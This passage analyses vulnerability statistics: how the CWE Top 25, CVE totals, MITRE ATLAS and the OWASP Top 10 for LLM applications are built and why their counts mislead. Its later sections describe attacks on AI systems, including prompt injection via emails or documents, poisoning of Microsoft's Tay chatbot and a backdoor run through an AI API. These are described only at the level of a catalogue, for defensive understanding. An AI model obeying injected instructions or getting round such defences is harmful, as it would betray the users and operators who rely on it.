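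The ranking also depends on how finely the list divides mistakes. Suppose MITRE split cross-site scripting into two entries with 60 records each and the same average severity. SQL injection would then be the most common weakness, with a frequency of 1 and a score of 80. Each half of cross-site scripting would have a frequency of (60 − 20) ÷ (70 − 20), or 0.8, and a score of 36. SQL injection would move into first place even though the vulnerabilities in the data had not changed.

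The latest list, for 2025, is based on 39,080 CVE records, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed*. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities* gives the first five places:

1. Cross-site scripting
2. SQL injection
3. Cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send unwanted requests to another site
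4. Missing authorization, which is the shop package's failure to check whose order a customer is viewing
5. Out-of-bounds write, in which a program writes outside its allotted memory

The rest of the top ten are path traversal, code injection, operating-system command injection, reading outside the allotted memory, and using memory after releasing it.

MITRE previously converted the weakness in each record to an entry in a smaller, standard set, but for the 2025 Top 25 it mostly counted the entries that the records cited. Six entries were new to the list, including some for buffer overflows and one for improper access control. Improper access control is a pillar, so the list now ranks an entry that MITRE discourages people from using.

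Out-of-bounds write also fell from second place to fifth. This may be partly because some records MITRE would once have converted to this entry now count towards narrower buffer overflow entries. If so, the fall is weak evidence that programmers are making the mistake less often.

In January 2026 MITRE published a separate top ten based on CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, which lists vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. The two rankings can differ because a mistake can be very common in CVE records without attackers exploiting it much.

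### How reliably people and models choose an entry

All of these counts depend on whether the records cite the right weakness. In a May 2026 podcast, MITRE's Steve Christey and Connor Mullaly, who leads the Top 25, discussed common mapping problems. According to MITRE's summary, the main one was choosing entries that were too broad, or that MITRE discourages, when more specific ones were available. They also advised mapping the underlying mistake and not just its impact.

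That advice is hard to follow without the source code. An outsider may see that a crafted request lets an attacker run commands on a server, but several different mistakes could have this effect.

A CVE record can also cite the wrong CWE entry by accident. vuln.today's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists CVE records that cite CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection. One record concerns an installer for building-control software, which an attacker can make load the wrong file, and the flaw has no apparent connection with language models. CWE-427 covers programs that search for files in unsafe places, so the most likely explanation is that somebody typed an extra 1.

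These examples show what kinds of error people make, but not how often. Measuring the error rate would require experts to independently work out the right entry for a large sample of records, and even they might disagree on many of them about the level or which link in a chain to cite.

Language models have similar difficulties. At an online forum on AI-enabled vulnerability discovery on 30 July (CVE Program, 2026), Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University presented research on whether models could identify the CWE entry for vulnerable code. The models were better at telling whether code was vulnerable than at choosing the entry, and they sometimes picked the wrong entry from the right family of weaknesses. Okeke's results supported using models to narrow down the candidates, but not relying on them for the final classification.

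The program's notes on the talk do not include accuracy figures. Okeke also acknowledged that some entries in the answer key may be wrong. The key came from a data set called SecVulEval, which took its mappings from the National Vulnerability Database. A model would lose a mark for choosing the right entry where the database had the wrong one, and could gain marks by reproducing the database's usual choices, including its mistakes.

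A model's score must also depend on the level at which a researcher marks its answers. A model that answers "code injection" when the correct answer is "SQL injection" is wrong at the base level but right at the broader level of injection. Knowing only that the weakness is some form of injection may be enough to decide what training a team of programmers needs, but it is not enough for the Top 25, which ranks the two weaknesses separately.

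### The entries for AI

MITRE classes four CWE weaknesses as specific to AI. They differ in whether the mistake is in the model or in the software around it, which affects who could repair it.

| Entry | Level | Added | Where the mistake lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039, adversarial inputs to recognition systems | Class | Before 2024 | Mainly the model |
| CWE-1426, unvalidated model output | Base | July 2024 | Surrounding software |
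| CWE-1427, prompt injection | Base | November 2024 | Surrounding software and the model |
| CWE-1434, unsafe inference settings | Base | September 2025 | Configuration |

CWE-1039 covers systems that recognise images, sounds and other complex inputs but fail to detect or handle inputs that someone has altered to make them recognise the wrong thing. For example, a few stickers might make a car's camera system read a stop sign as a speed limit. The wrong answer comes from the model's parameters, so the mistake is mainly in the model, though a separate program could check for suspicious inputs. The entry is older than current chat assistants. MITRE updated it as an AI-related weakness in CWE 4.15, according to PointGuard AI's *MITRE Adds AI-Related Weaknesses to the CWE Framework*.

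MITRE added CWE-1426 in the same release. It applies when a product uses a generative model's output without adequately checking that it complies with the product's security, content or privacy policy. The definition is based on the assumption that nobody can directly control what the model produces, so the mistake is in the surrounding software. CVE Find's *Détail du CWE-1426* (2024), which reproduces MITRE's text, includes a warning that developers may rely too heavily on input filters and model alignment (training a model to behave as intended).

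Although CWE-1426 is a base entry, MITRE discourages mapping vulnerabilities to it, and GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* lists only three CVE records that cite it. It is also unusually high in the hierarchy for a base, because its parent is the pillar for improper neutralization, with no class in between.

CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection, applies when a product builds prompts from outside data in a way that the model fails to distinguish users' text from the developer's instructions. The security company Praetorian submitted it in June 2024, and MITRE included parts of two proposals from 2023. MITRE allows mapping vulnerabilities to this entry, but cautions in its mapping notes that a different weakness may be the root cause in some cases, including jailbreaking and prompts that draw on third-party sources the product should not have trusted.

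This definition places the mistake in the surrounding software, in how the product constructs its prompts. That is clearly the right place for command injection, the entry's parent. A programmer can usually prevent command injection by keeping data separate from commands, or by neutralizing the few characters that have a special meaning. A language model has no fixed set of special characters, because an attacker can write instructions in ordinary English. According to CIRCL's copy of the entry, the model often has no way to tell which text is malicious, and the weakness can arise during training, among other stages. Part of the mistake, if it is a mistake, is in the model, although careful programming can limit what an injected instruction achieves.

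CWE-1434 covers inference parameters, the settings that control how a model generates text. One of them, temperature, sets how random the model's word choices are. The weakness is choosing settings that produce an unacceptably high rate of errors or unexpected outputs. The entry cites a study of coding models that invent the names of software packages. This is a security problem because an attacker can publish a harmful package under an invented name and wait for someone to install it. An engineer can correct the mistake by changing the configuration, without retraining the model.

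CVE Find's *CWE-1434 Detail* (2025), another copy of MITRE's text, explains why vulnerability reports may not name such settings as the root cause. A report may focus on the harm, such as an attacker running code, and a researcher testing a product from outside may be unable to see its settings. A class can therefore have few recorded instances either because it is rare or because nobody can recognise it from the available evidence.

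In April 2026, without adding any new weaknesses, MITRE collected the four entries in a new view, together with 13 ordinary software weaknesses that often appear in AI products, such as path traversal and missing authorization. CWE 5.0 has 16 new weaknesses, but MITRE's list of changes shows no entries added to or removed from the AI-specific group, so it apparently still has four.

MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* explains that progress has been slow because much of the research on AI security describes attacks, and it is still difficult to separate a common attack from the weakness that makes it possible. MITRE also notes that CWE usually defines a weakness as insecure behavior, whether it comes from design, code, configuration or data. A flaw in what a model has learned could therefore qualify, even if no line of code is wrong. But someone would still have to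 describe the flaw as a mistake, and "the model sometimes obeys the wrong person" is closer to a description of the result.

Few CVE records cite the prompt injection entry, though the number is growing. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* listed 19 in October 2026, and CIRCL had 29 by mid-November. Both databases take these records from the CVE list. The vuln.today page had 17 in early November, so the misfiled installer, probably a typing error, makes up about 6 percent of its total.

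## What a total of entries can and cannot show

CVE gained 48,171 records in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), and more than twice as many in the first eleven months of 2026. A flaw enters the total only if someone finds it, reports it and gets a CNA to publish a record. Any of these steps can change while the software stays the same, so the increase does not mean that software became twice as insecure.

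### CVE's yearly totals

Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts CVE records by the month in which they appeared. Its monthly figures add up to these totals:

| Year | CVE records published | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 14,287 | |
| 2021 | 19,862 | +39% |
| 2022 | 24,647 | +24% |
| 2023 | 28,312 | +15% |
| 2024 | 39,718 | +40% |
| 2025 | 47,801 | +20% |
| 2026, to 5 December | 109,348 | +129% so far |

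Most of the growth in 2026 came late in the year, with 4,275 new records in January and 17,223 in November. CVE opened in 1999 and took until 2018 to reach 100,000 entries. Rapid7 published *CVE 100K* (2018) to mark the milestone.

Sources disagree slightly even about a finished year. The news site The Stack reports 48,185 records for 2025, 384 more than the sum of Epoch AI's monthly counts. One likely reason is that CNAs reject some records after publishing them. *Software vulnerabilities published per month* (Poleg, 2026) rechecks the latest three months of NVD figures at every update because late publications and rejections still change them. According to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, counted 100,222 records for 2026 on 13 November, while another tracker had 97,664 the next morning.

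The disagreement over growth is larger. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the count of vulnerability disclosures by Google's researchers more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Epoch AI's count nearly tripled over the same months, from 4,275 to 12,252.

### How a total can double

*Buying Into the Bias* (Christey and Martin, 2013) describes four kinds of bias in vulnerability statistics. Selection bias comes from what researchers choose to examine and which announcements a database's staff have time to read. Publication bias comes from what people disclose and what a database accepts. Abstraction bias, Christey and Martin's own term, comes from differences in what databases count as one entry. One database may give ten flaws a single identifier while another gives each flaw its own. Measurement bias comes from errors in analysis, such as accepting a harmless bug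 as a vulnerability or misjudging a vulnerability's severity.

A few researchers can greatly change the totals. In August 2008, one researcher with a crude but effective method of finding symbolic-link flaws caused a spike in entries for them, though programmers were presumably not making the mistake more often. Another researcher, who had published many flaws in industrial control systems, stopped releasing details because they had become valuable to his new business. That decision would lower the number of entries without making the systems safer.

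In the following invented example, a set of programs contains 1,000 flaws throughout. Three separate changes each double the number of IDs.

| What changes | Flaws found | Flaws given an ID | Flaws per ID | IDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 50 | 2 | 25 |
| Researchers search harder | 200 | 100 | 2 | 50 |
| CNAs accept every flaw found | 100 | 100 | 2 | 50 |
| CNAs stop merging flaws | 100 | 50 | 1 | 50 |

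Someone who sees only the last column cannot tell which change took place. In practice several changes happen together, and they can cancel out. If researchers found twice as many flaws while CNAs merged twice as many under each ID, the total would stay at 25.

A product may have more entries than its competitor because more people examined it, or because its supplier splits flaws that the competitor would merge. Christey and Martin add that the longer list may consist mostly of minor flaws. Severity scores do not reliably correct for this, because analysts often assume the worst possible impact when a report is vague. A ranking that multiplies frequency by severity, such as the CWE Top 25, can be distorted by both the counts and the scores.

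### When the numbering authorities change

After the Linux kernel project became a CNA in February 2024, it began assigning IDs to thousands of backported bug fixes, Epoch AI explains. These are repairs that programmers copy from the newest version of the kernel into older versions still in use. According to the project's documentation, the team prefers to number too many fixes rather than too few because almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, and this is often unclear when someone fixes it.

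CVE's total rose by 11,406 in 2024, partly because of the Linux kernel's new policy. A year earlier, programmers would probably have fixed many of these kernel bugs without assigning them CVE IDs. According to The Stack, the kernel had more CVEs in 2025 than any other product. That count is weak evidence of how secure the kernel is, because few other suppliers assign CVE IDs to their bug fixes so freely.

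*CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) compares the first four months of 2026 with the same months of 2025 and traces most of the unexpected growth in CVE records to two CNAs. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, went from 785 records to 4,313. It had enlarged its team and was giving CVE IDs to old advisories that previously had only GitHub's own identifiers, so some of its new records covered flaws that were already public. VulnCheck, which assigns CVE IDs to flaws that no other CNA has claimed, went from 26 to 837.

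A new CNA does not always add to the total, because it may number flaws that MITRE would otherwise have numbered. MITRE's own assignments fell by 29 percent over the same period, which Gamblin attributes to suppliers numbering their own flaws. But a supplier with its own CNA can also number flaws that nobody would have sent to MITRE, and there were 502 CNAs by the end of March 2026. Zero Day Clock (2026), a public tracker, therefore does not divide the number of exploited vulnerabilities by the number of CVE records. More CNAs mean more records, but they do not make attackers exploit more flaws, so the ratio would fall even if the danger were constant.

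Totals of exploited vulnerabilities also depend on what each source counts. For the first eight months of 2026, Google's researchers counted 141 and Zero Day Clock counted 674. Google's figure covers vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited in that period. Zero Day Clock dates each vulnerability by when any of several catalogs first listed it as exploited, so its total can include vulnerabilities that are years old.

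### AI-assisted searching and duplicate reports

GitHub's backlog cannot easily explain the rise in the monthly total from 6,824 in May to 17,223 in November. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching for flaws with AI, according to KIberblick. The timing loosely fits this explanation. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find vulnerabilities on its own. CVE's total for April was slightly lower than for March, and the steep climb began in the summer. Some delay makes sense, because finders usually give a supplier weeks or months to prepare a fix before they publish.

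At the CVE Program's forum in July 2026, some people who handle vulnerability reports said they were receiving at least ten times as many as before. They also complained of false positives and duplicate reports. Incorrect reports had become harder to dismiss at a glance because they now often looked as professional as correct ones. A minority had noticed no meaningful change. The more than 700 people who registered had chosen an event about AI-driven discovery, so those under the most pressure may well have been overrepresented. The organisers treated their survey as a trial run.

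Duplicate reports add more to a CNA's workload than to the total number of CVE records. A CNA that recognises five reports as the same flaw issues one ID. If it misses the connection, it may issue two, and one is later rejected. Ken Williams of Broadcom described a company finding a flaw itself and then receiving the same finding from an outsider months later. Checking for such cases takes time, and participants reported backlogs in publishing. AI can therefore multiply the reports CNAs receive without multiplying CVE records as much. Ben Edwards of Empirical Security said at the forum that a finding becomes a record only after people have reviewed it and coordinated its release.

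The CVE Program plans to make some AI companies CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), which can assign CVE IDs, for the flaws they find in other organisations' software. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is due to run for six months and then be reviewed. Participants must have people validate the findings and must check for duplicates before assigning an ID. They may not assign IDs to flaws in the products of a supplier that is itself a CNA. For other suppliers' products, they may assign an ID if no other CNA has done so within 72 hours.

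The pilot's terms could raise or lower the count. They exclude flaws that an attacker could reach only in installations that are unsupported or have no real importance for security, though a less selective CNA might have given those flaws IDs. But every public disclosure that meets CVE's criteria should get an ID, however minor the flaw.

### From findings to identifiers: Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic's public ledger shows how far apart findings and identifiers can be. The company uses its models to search open-source software and reports flaws to the maintainers, the people who look after each project. Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for 2 November:

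| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| **All reported to maintainers** | **5,087** |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |
| CVE records | 230 |
| GitHub advisories | 503 |

Anthropic counts identifiers over the whole ledger, and one finding can have several. The 733 identifiers therefore do not belong to 733 findings, and dividing 230 by 5,087 to get 4.5 percent does not give the share of reported vulnerabilities that have a CVE ID. A finding in Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, has both a CVE ID and a GitHub advisory. One in the FreeBSD operating system has two CVE IDs, and its title names faults in two different functions, so the CNA may have judged them independently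 fixable.

A finding without an identifier may still be a real vulnerability. Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory, and some have shipped a fix without one. Others may not have dealt with the report yet.

Not every reported finding is a vulnerability, either. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examines 34 published reports that Anthropic's scanner produced for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The maintainers had rejected 19, confirmed six as low in severity, and not yet assessed the other nine. Results from one project cannot give an error rate for all 680 projects in the ledger, but they are a reason not to treat 5,087 as a count of vulnerabilities in CVE's sense.

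The outside firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that they reviewed only about 17 percent of the candidates, so the rate cannot be applied to the rest. A bug also counted as valid even if someone else had already reported it or the maintainers do not intend to fix it. A duplicate is a valid finding but should not get a new ID.

VulnCheck noticed that findings marked as duplicates rose from two in early September to more than 1,600 in November. It argued that other people find the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. That is plausible, but Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so the jump may partly reflect when someone checked for duplicates rather than when they arose.

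VulnCheck also keeps its own list of CVEs credited to Anthropic, which had 442 entries by 9 November, nearly twice the ledger's 230. Its staff read the ledger and also search CVE records, advisories and Linux kernel changes for credits. Even 442 is only about 0.5 percent of the year's CVEs, so findings publicly credited to Anthropic account for very little of the growth in 2026. AI as a whole may account for much more, because many other people search for vulnerabilities with AI tools, and companies that use Anthropic's models on their own products can fix what they find without telling anyone.

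Publishing flaws sooner can also look like finding more of them. Later in November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened the company's usual wait before publishing flaws from 90 days to 30 for serious ones and 45 for others. Suppose a company reports 100 serious flaws every month and cuts its wait from three months to one at the start of November. In December it publishes the flaws it reported in both September and November, for a total of 200. It publishes another 200 in January and returns to 100 in February. A chart of published flaws would show a two-month surge, even though the company found flaws at a constant rate.

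### Fitting curves to the counts

Researchers have used counts like these to estimate how many vulnerabilities remain in a product. They fit a curve, called a vulnerability discovery model, to the number found over time. A well-known one, the Alhazmi–Malaiya logistic model, assumes that

rate of discovery = *A* × (number found so far) × (*B* − number found so far)

where *B* is the number that people will eventually find and *A* sets the speed. Discovery is slow at first, while few people use or study the product. It speeds up as the product becomes popular, then slows as the remaining flaws run out. The peak comes when people have found half of them, so if discovery peaks after 140 flaws, *B* is 280.

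What a total shows depends on which database the researcher counts from. In *Which Is the Right Source for Vulnerability Studies?*, Massacci and Nguyen (2010) compared the databases used in such studies, tested them on Firefox, and found that different sources could lead to completely different results. This would be expected if the sources use different units, since one supplier's advisory may cover several flaws that have separate entries elsewhere. In a later comparison of models on several web browsers, they found that a straight line worked best for the first 6 to 12 months after a release, and logistic curves after that.

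A consistent difference in units does limited harm. If every ID covers exactly four flaws, the curve for IDs is a quarter as high as the curve for flaws but peaks at the same time. The researcher gets a *B* of 70 instead of 280 and can still correctly conclude that discovery is slowing. A change of unit partway through does more harm. In this invented example, a CNA merges four flaws under each ID for four years and then gives each flaw its own ID.

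| Year | Flaws found | Flaws per ID | IDs issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 40 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 80 | 4 | 20 |
| 4 | 80 | 4 | 20 |
| 5 | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| 6 | 20 | 1 | 20 |

In the fifth year researchers find half as many flaws as in the fourth, but the number of IDs doubles. An analyst who fits the model at the end of that year sees 95 IDs and a rate that still seems to be rising. On a logistic curve, a rising rate means at least half the total is still to come, so the analyst expects at least 95 more IDs, although only 20 flaws are left.

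These models therefore work only if the average number of flaws per entry stays the same over the whole period counted. Search effort must also follow the pattern built into the curve, which a sudden supply of AI tools would upset. One supplier's records for one product, between two policy changes, might meet both conditions. CVE's full list does not, because CVE changed to independent fixability after 2016 and the kernel project joined in 2024.

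Even forecasting only the number of records, not the number of underlying flaws, requires the publishing process to stay roughly stable. Gamblin's revised model of May 2026 used daily counts through the end of April and assumed that current practice would continue. It predicted 5,593 records for November, about a third of the actual number. In February, FIRST, an association of incident response teams, had forecast a median of 59,427 records for the year, with a 90 percent interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026). At November's pace, the year's total will pass the top of that interval before the end of December.

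## Attack techniques and ranked risks: MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP Top 10

A CVE entry describes a mistake in one product, and a CWE entry describes a general type of mistake. MITRE ATLAS, a widely used catalog of AI security, instead lists attack techniques. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, also widely used, ranks the risks that its contributors consider most serious for software built on large language models (LLMs). Some ATLAS techniques work against products that have no flaw, and some OWASP risks can cause harm without an attacker.

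### How ATLAS is organised

ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. According to MITRE's *ATLAS Data*, a guide to the catalog's data files, MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, an older catalog of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. ATLAS has five main kinds of entry:

- A tactic is an attacker's short-term goal, such as getting into a system or taking data out of it.
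- A technique is a way of reaching that goal, such as prompt injection.
- A sub-technique is a narrower form of a technique. In indirect prompt injection, for example, the instructions arrive in an email or document that the model reads.
- A mitigation is a general defence against one or more techniques.
- A case study breaks an attack, or a researcher's demonstration of one, into the techniques it involved.

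MITRE's website shows each tactic as a column, with its techniques listed beneath it. A technique appears in several columns if attackers use it for several goals, so adding up the columns counts some techniques more than once.

ATT&CK grew out of exercises on MITRE's own network. From 2010, MITRE researchers used part of the network as a "living lab", where one team imitated known intruders while another tried to detect them. Both teams needed a list of what intruders do, to plan attacks and to measure how many the defenders noticed. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) dates the first version to September 2013. MITRE published the catalog in May 2015, with 96 techniques under 9 tactics.

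ATLAS takes 14 of its 16 tactics from ATT&CK, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. The other two are specific to AI. In AI model access, the attacker gains a way to query a model or access its parameters. In AI attack staging, the attacker prepares an attack on the model, for instance by training a similar model to practise on.

### Why ATT&CK lists techniques and not flaws

Strom and colleagues place techniques between broad stages of attack and individual exploits. Some models divide an attack into a few stages, which are too general to show what an intruder does on a particular machine. Exploit databases are specific, but they contain little about when an attacker would use an exploit or how hard that would be. There are also very many exploits, and defenders can do little about them as a group except scan for vulnerable software, install patches quickly and watch for known traces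 of attacks. A technique is general enough to cover many exploits and specific enough for a defender to look for it.

Techniques also cover attacks that don't involve a vulnerability. Suppose a thief steals a manager's password, logs in to the theatre ticketing program and downloads the customer list. The program works as its makers intended, so a CNA would have no vulnerability to number. ATT&CK lists this technique as Valid Accounts.

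SQL injection ranks second in the CWE Top 25 but has no entry of its own in ATT&CK. According to Strom and colleagues, intruders mainly use it to break into servers that are open to the public, and its many forms do not differ much in how defenders detect or prevent them. MITRE therefore describes it within a broader technique, Exploit Public-Facing Application. Process injection, in which an attacker runs code inside a legitimate running program, has its own entry because many groups of attackers use it and defenders need different information to detect it than they need for related methods.

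The six findings in the theatre program received five CVE IDs and belonged to two CWE classes. An outsider who used any of those flaws to break into the theatre's server would be using the same ATT&CK technique.

### What earns a technique an entry

When MITRE's analysts learn of a new behavior, they can add a technique or sub-technique, or expand an existing entry. The 2018 design paper recommends comparing the behavior with existing techniques by its goal, how attackers carry it out, who uses it, what it requires, and how defenders can detect and prevent it. If neither the method nor the defense differs much, the behavior probably belongs in an existing entry.

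The analysts also ask whether defenders would treat the behavior separately and whether a new entry would be useful to them. ATT&CK's test therefore depends partly on the people who use ATT&CK, unlike CVE's test of independent fixability, which at least in principle concerns only the product. MITRE could reasonably split a technique because new monitoring tools had made two forms of it easy to tell apart, even if attackers had not changed their behavior.

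By 2020, some ATT&CK techniques were very broad and others covered only one action. MITRE introduced sub-techniques that year to make techniques more consistent in breadth and reduce their number. Each sub-technique has only one parent, which avoids the double counting that can occur in CWE. Before this change, the security company Tripwire had argued that ATT&CK's content was ad hoc and might have serious gaps, since MITRE did not intend it to be exhaustive. MITRE still revises the groupings, and in April 2026 it split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to its *Updates* (2026).

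ATT&CK also requires evidence that attackers use a technique or are likely to. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* names public threat intelligence and incident reports as the main source. MITRE also accepts published research on methods close to those attackers already use, because attackers often adopt them quickly. Strom and colleagues expected that a similar catalog for a field with few known attacks would have to rely more on theory and on red teams, the testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses.

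ATLAS includes techniques that no criminal is known to have used. In 2025 MITRE began grading each technique by the strength of the evidence for it (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). A "feasible" technique has worked in a research or academic setting. A "demonstrated" one has worked in a test on a realistic system, and attackers have used a "realized" one in an actual incident. Anyone counting the methods attackers use should filter the website for realized techniques, since the full total also includes laboratory results.

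### How large ATLAS is

The May 2026 release of ATLAS has 57 case studies and 101 techniques, up from 30 techniques in October 2021 (MITRE, 2021).

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 16 | 101 | Probably 69 | 57 |

EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, says ATLAS has 170 techniques, although its counts of tactics and case studies match the May release. It most likely included sub-techniques in its total, which would mean there are 69 sub-techniques. Both totals can be correct, but a reader who compared 84 techniques in November with 170 in May would wrongly conclude that the catalog had doubled in six months.

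Much of the growth comes from organised efforts to document techniques. Zenity Labs, a security company's research group, helped add 14 techniques concerning AI agents in autumn 2025. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with 16 companies, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, contributed to more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. Some of the growth reflects the new targets attackers gained in this period as companies began to use agents, but the number of techniques also depends on how many people work with MITRE. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, so any published total soon goes out of date.

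### From an event to technique IDs

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot on Twitter that learned from its conversations. Users organised to send it abusive messages, and Tay began to write abuse of its own. Microsoft withdrew it within a day. ATLAS has a case study of this attack, AML.CS0009, which divides it into four steps:

| What happened | Technique | ID | Tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
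| Anyone on Twitter could talk to Tay | AI-enabled product or service | AML.T0047 | AI model access |
| Users' messages became training data | AI supply chain compromise: data | AML.T0010.002 | Initial access |
| Repeated abuse skewed the data | Poison training data | AML.T0020 | Persistence |
| Tay wrote abusive messages | Erode AI model integrity | AML.T0031 | Impact |

The first step is ordinary use of the product, which ATLAS includes because an attacker needs some way to reach the model and a defender may be able to restrict that access. The case study would have four IDs whether one user or ten thousand had sent the messages. If someone poisoned another company's chatbot in the same way, MITRE could write a second case study using the same four IDs.

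An event can also prompt MITRE to add techniques to ATLAS. In February 2026 MITRE published an investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers. An unofficial guide, *MITRE ATLAS*, attributes seven new techniques to the investigation and links one CVE ID, CVE-2026-25253, to it.

Another case study in the guide covers SesameOp, a backdoor that received commands through OpenAI's Assistants API. The attackers used the API to store and fetch messages, much as any developer would. ATLAS can describe this technique, but OpenAI's product had no vulnerability to which a CNA could assign a CVE ID.

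### How OWASP chooses ten risks

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation known for its ranking of risks to web applications. It published its first Top 10 for LLM applications in 2023. Contributors wrote up 43 candidate threats, then voted in several rounds until ten were left.

The project followed a similar process for the 2025 edition, which came out in November 2024. In the announcement by OWASP (2024), project lead Steve Wilson described brainstorming sessions, votes and feedback from people working in the field. According to Malware News, the team had also surveyed experts on emerging risks that might not yet appear in its data.

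OWASP set the length of its list at ten before anyone proposed a candidate, so it would have had ten entries whether contributors wrote up 20 threats or 200. A new risk can enter only if another leaves or the editors merge two. CVE can grow when researchers find more flaws, and ATLAS can grow when MITRE learns of more techniques, but the OWASP total stays at ten even if the number of risks changes.

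The third edition came out in August 2026. SC Media reports its ranking, and HackerOne's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs 2025* gives the previous edition's ranking.

| Risk, in 2026 order | What it covers | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behavior in ways the developer did not intend | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals confidential data | 2 | 6 |
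| 3. Excessive agency | The model has more functions, permissions or freedom to act than it needs | 6 | 8 |
| 4. Supply chain | Models, data or software from other suppliers are unsafe | 3 | 5 |
| 5. Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the training data or the model | 4 | 3 |
| 6. Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs or shuts out other users | 10 | 4, as model denial of service |
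| 7. Misinformation | False output is credible enough for people or programs to act on | 9 | 9, as overreliance |
| 8. Hidden context exposure | Users extract instructions or other text meant only for the model | 7, as system prompt leakage | None |
| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | The database from which the model retrieves documents is insecure | 8 | None |
| 10. Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | 5 | 2 |

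OWASP dropped two of its 2023 entries, insecure plugin design and model theft, from the 2025 list. An attacker can imitate a model by sending it a very large number of queries and training another model on the answers, and OWASP now covers this form of theft under unbounded consumption. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* mentions such cloning alongside high costs and interrupted service. OWASP apparently groups this theft with overload because attackers can cause both by sending too many requests.

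OWASP kept the same ten subjects in 2026 but changed the rank of eight. It renamed system prompt leakage because the hidden text a model receives can include descriptions of its tools and passages from company policies, as well as the developers' instructions.

Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth, the largest drop, even though OWASP widened the entry to cover more kinds of software that display a model's output. Advait Patel, a security engineer, told ReversingLabs that the entry fell because the risks above it had become more urgent. A risk can worsen and still drop in the ranking if others worsen faster.

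### Where the vote and the incidents disagree

For the 2026 edition, OWASP compared its contributors' votes with 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Automated classifiers sorted 6,639 of the records, about 86 percent, and the rest had too little detail to classify. The votes made up three-quarters of the weight in the final ranking and the records one quarter. The project's leaders reasoned that a single unreliable year of data should not overrule hundreds of practitioners.

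These invented scores, out of 100, show how much the weights can matter:

| Risk | Vote | Records | Score with weights of 75 and 25 | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 100 | 10 | 77.5 | 55 |
| Excessive agency | 70 | 75 | 71.25 | 72.5 |
| Misinformation | 25 | 90 | 41.25 | 57.5 |

Prompt injection ranks first of the three with OWASP's weights but last with equal weights, even though the votes and records are the same.

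The vote and the records produced very different rankings. Contributors voted prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on the records alone, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Misinformation, which was near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the records, rose two places.

OWASP attributes the low number of prompt injections to a "defense effect", in which security teams work so hard to stop prompt injection that few clear examples reach public databases. This may be true, but the way records are classified could also lower the number. If a stranger's email makes an assistant leak its owner's messages, a classifier may file the record under sensitive information disclosure, since the leak is what the victim notices. CNAs have also cited CWE's prompt injection entry in only a few dozen records, and OWASP may have drawn its data from databases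 that use those records.

OWASP also interprets the two surprising counts differently, treating many records of misinformation as evidence of danger and few records of prompt injection as evidence of good defences. Each interpretation is reasonable by itself, but a low count could mean either a small risk or a large one that is well defended, so it can't justify ranking prompt injection first. That rank therefore depends on the voters' judgment, which may well be right, since developers still have no reliable way to stop a model from following instructions in text that it should only read.

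OWASP calls the records incidents, but they also differ in kind. The vulnerability databases list flaws, many of which may never have harmed anyone, while the database of harms lists events. One flaw that affects thousands of people could be a single record in a vulnerability database and many in the database of harms.

### The list for web applications has a denominator

OWASP has much better measurements for its older Top 10 for web applications. Organisations that test software report how many applications they tested and in how many they found a particular CWE weakness. The 2025 edition drew on data covering more than 2.8 million applications, according to the software company Respan.

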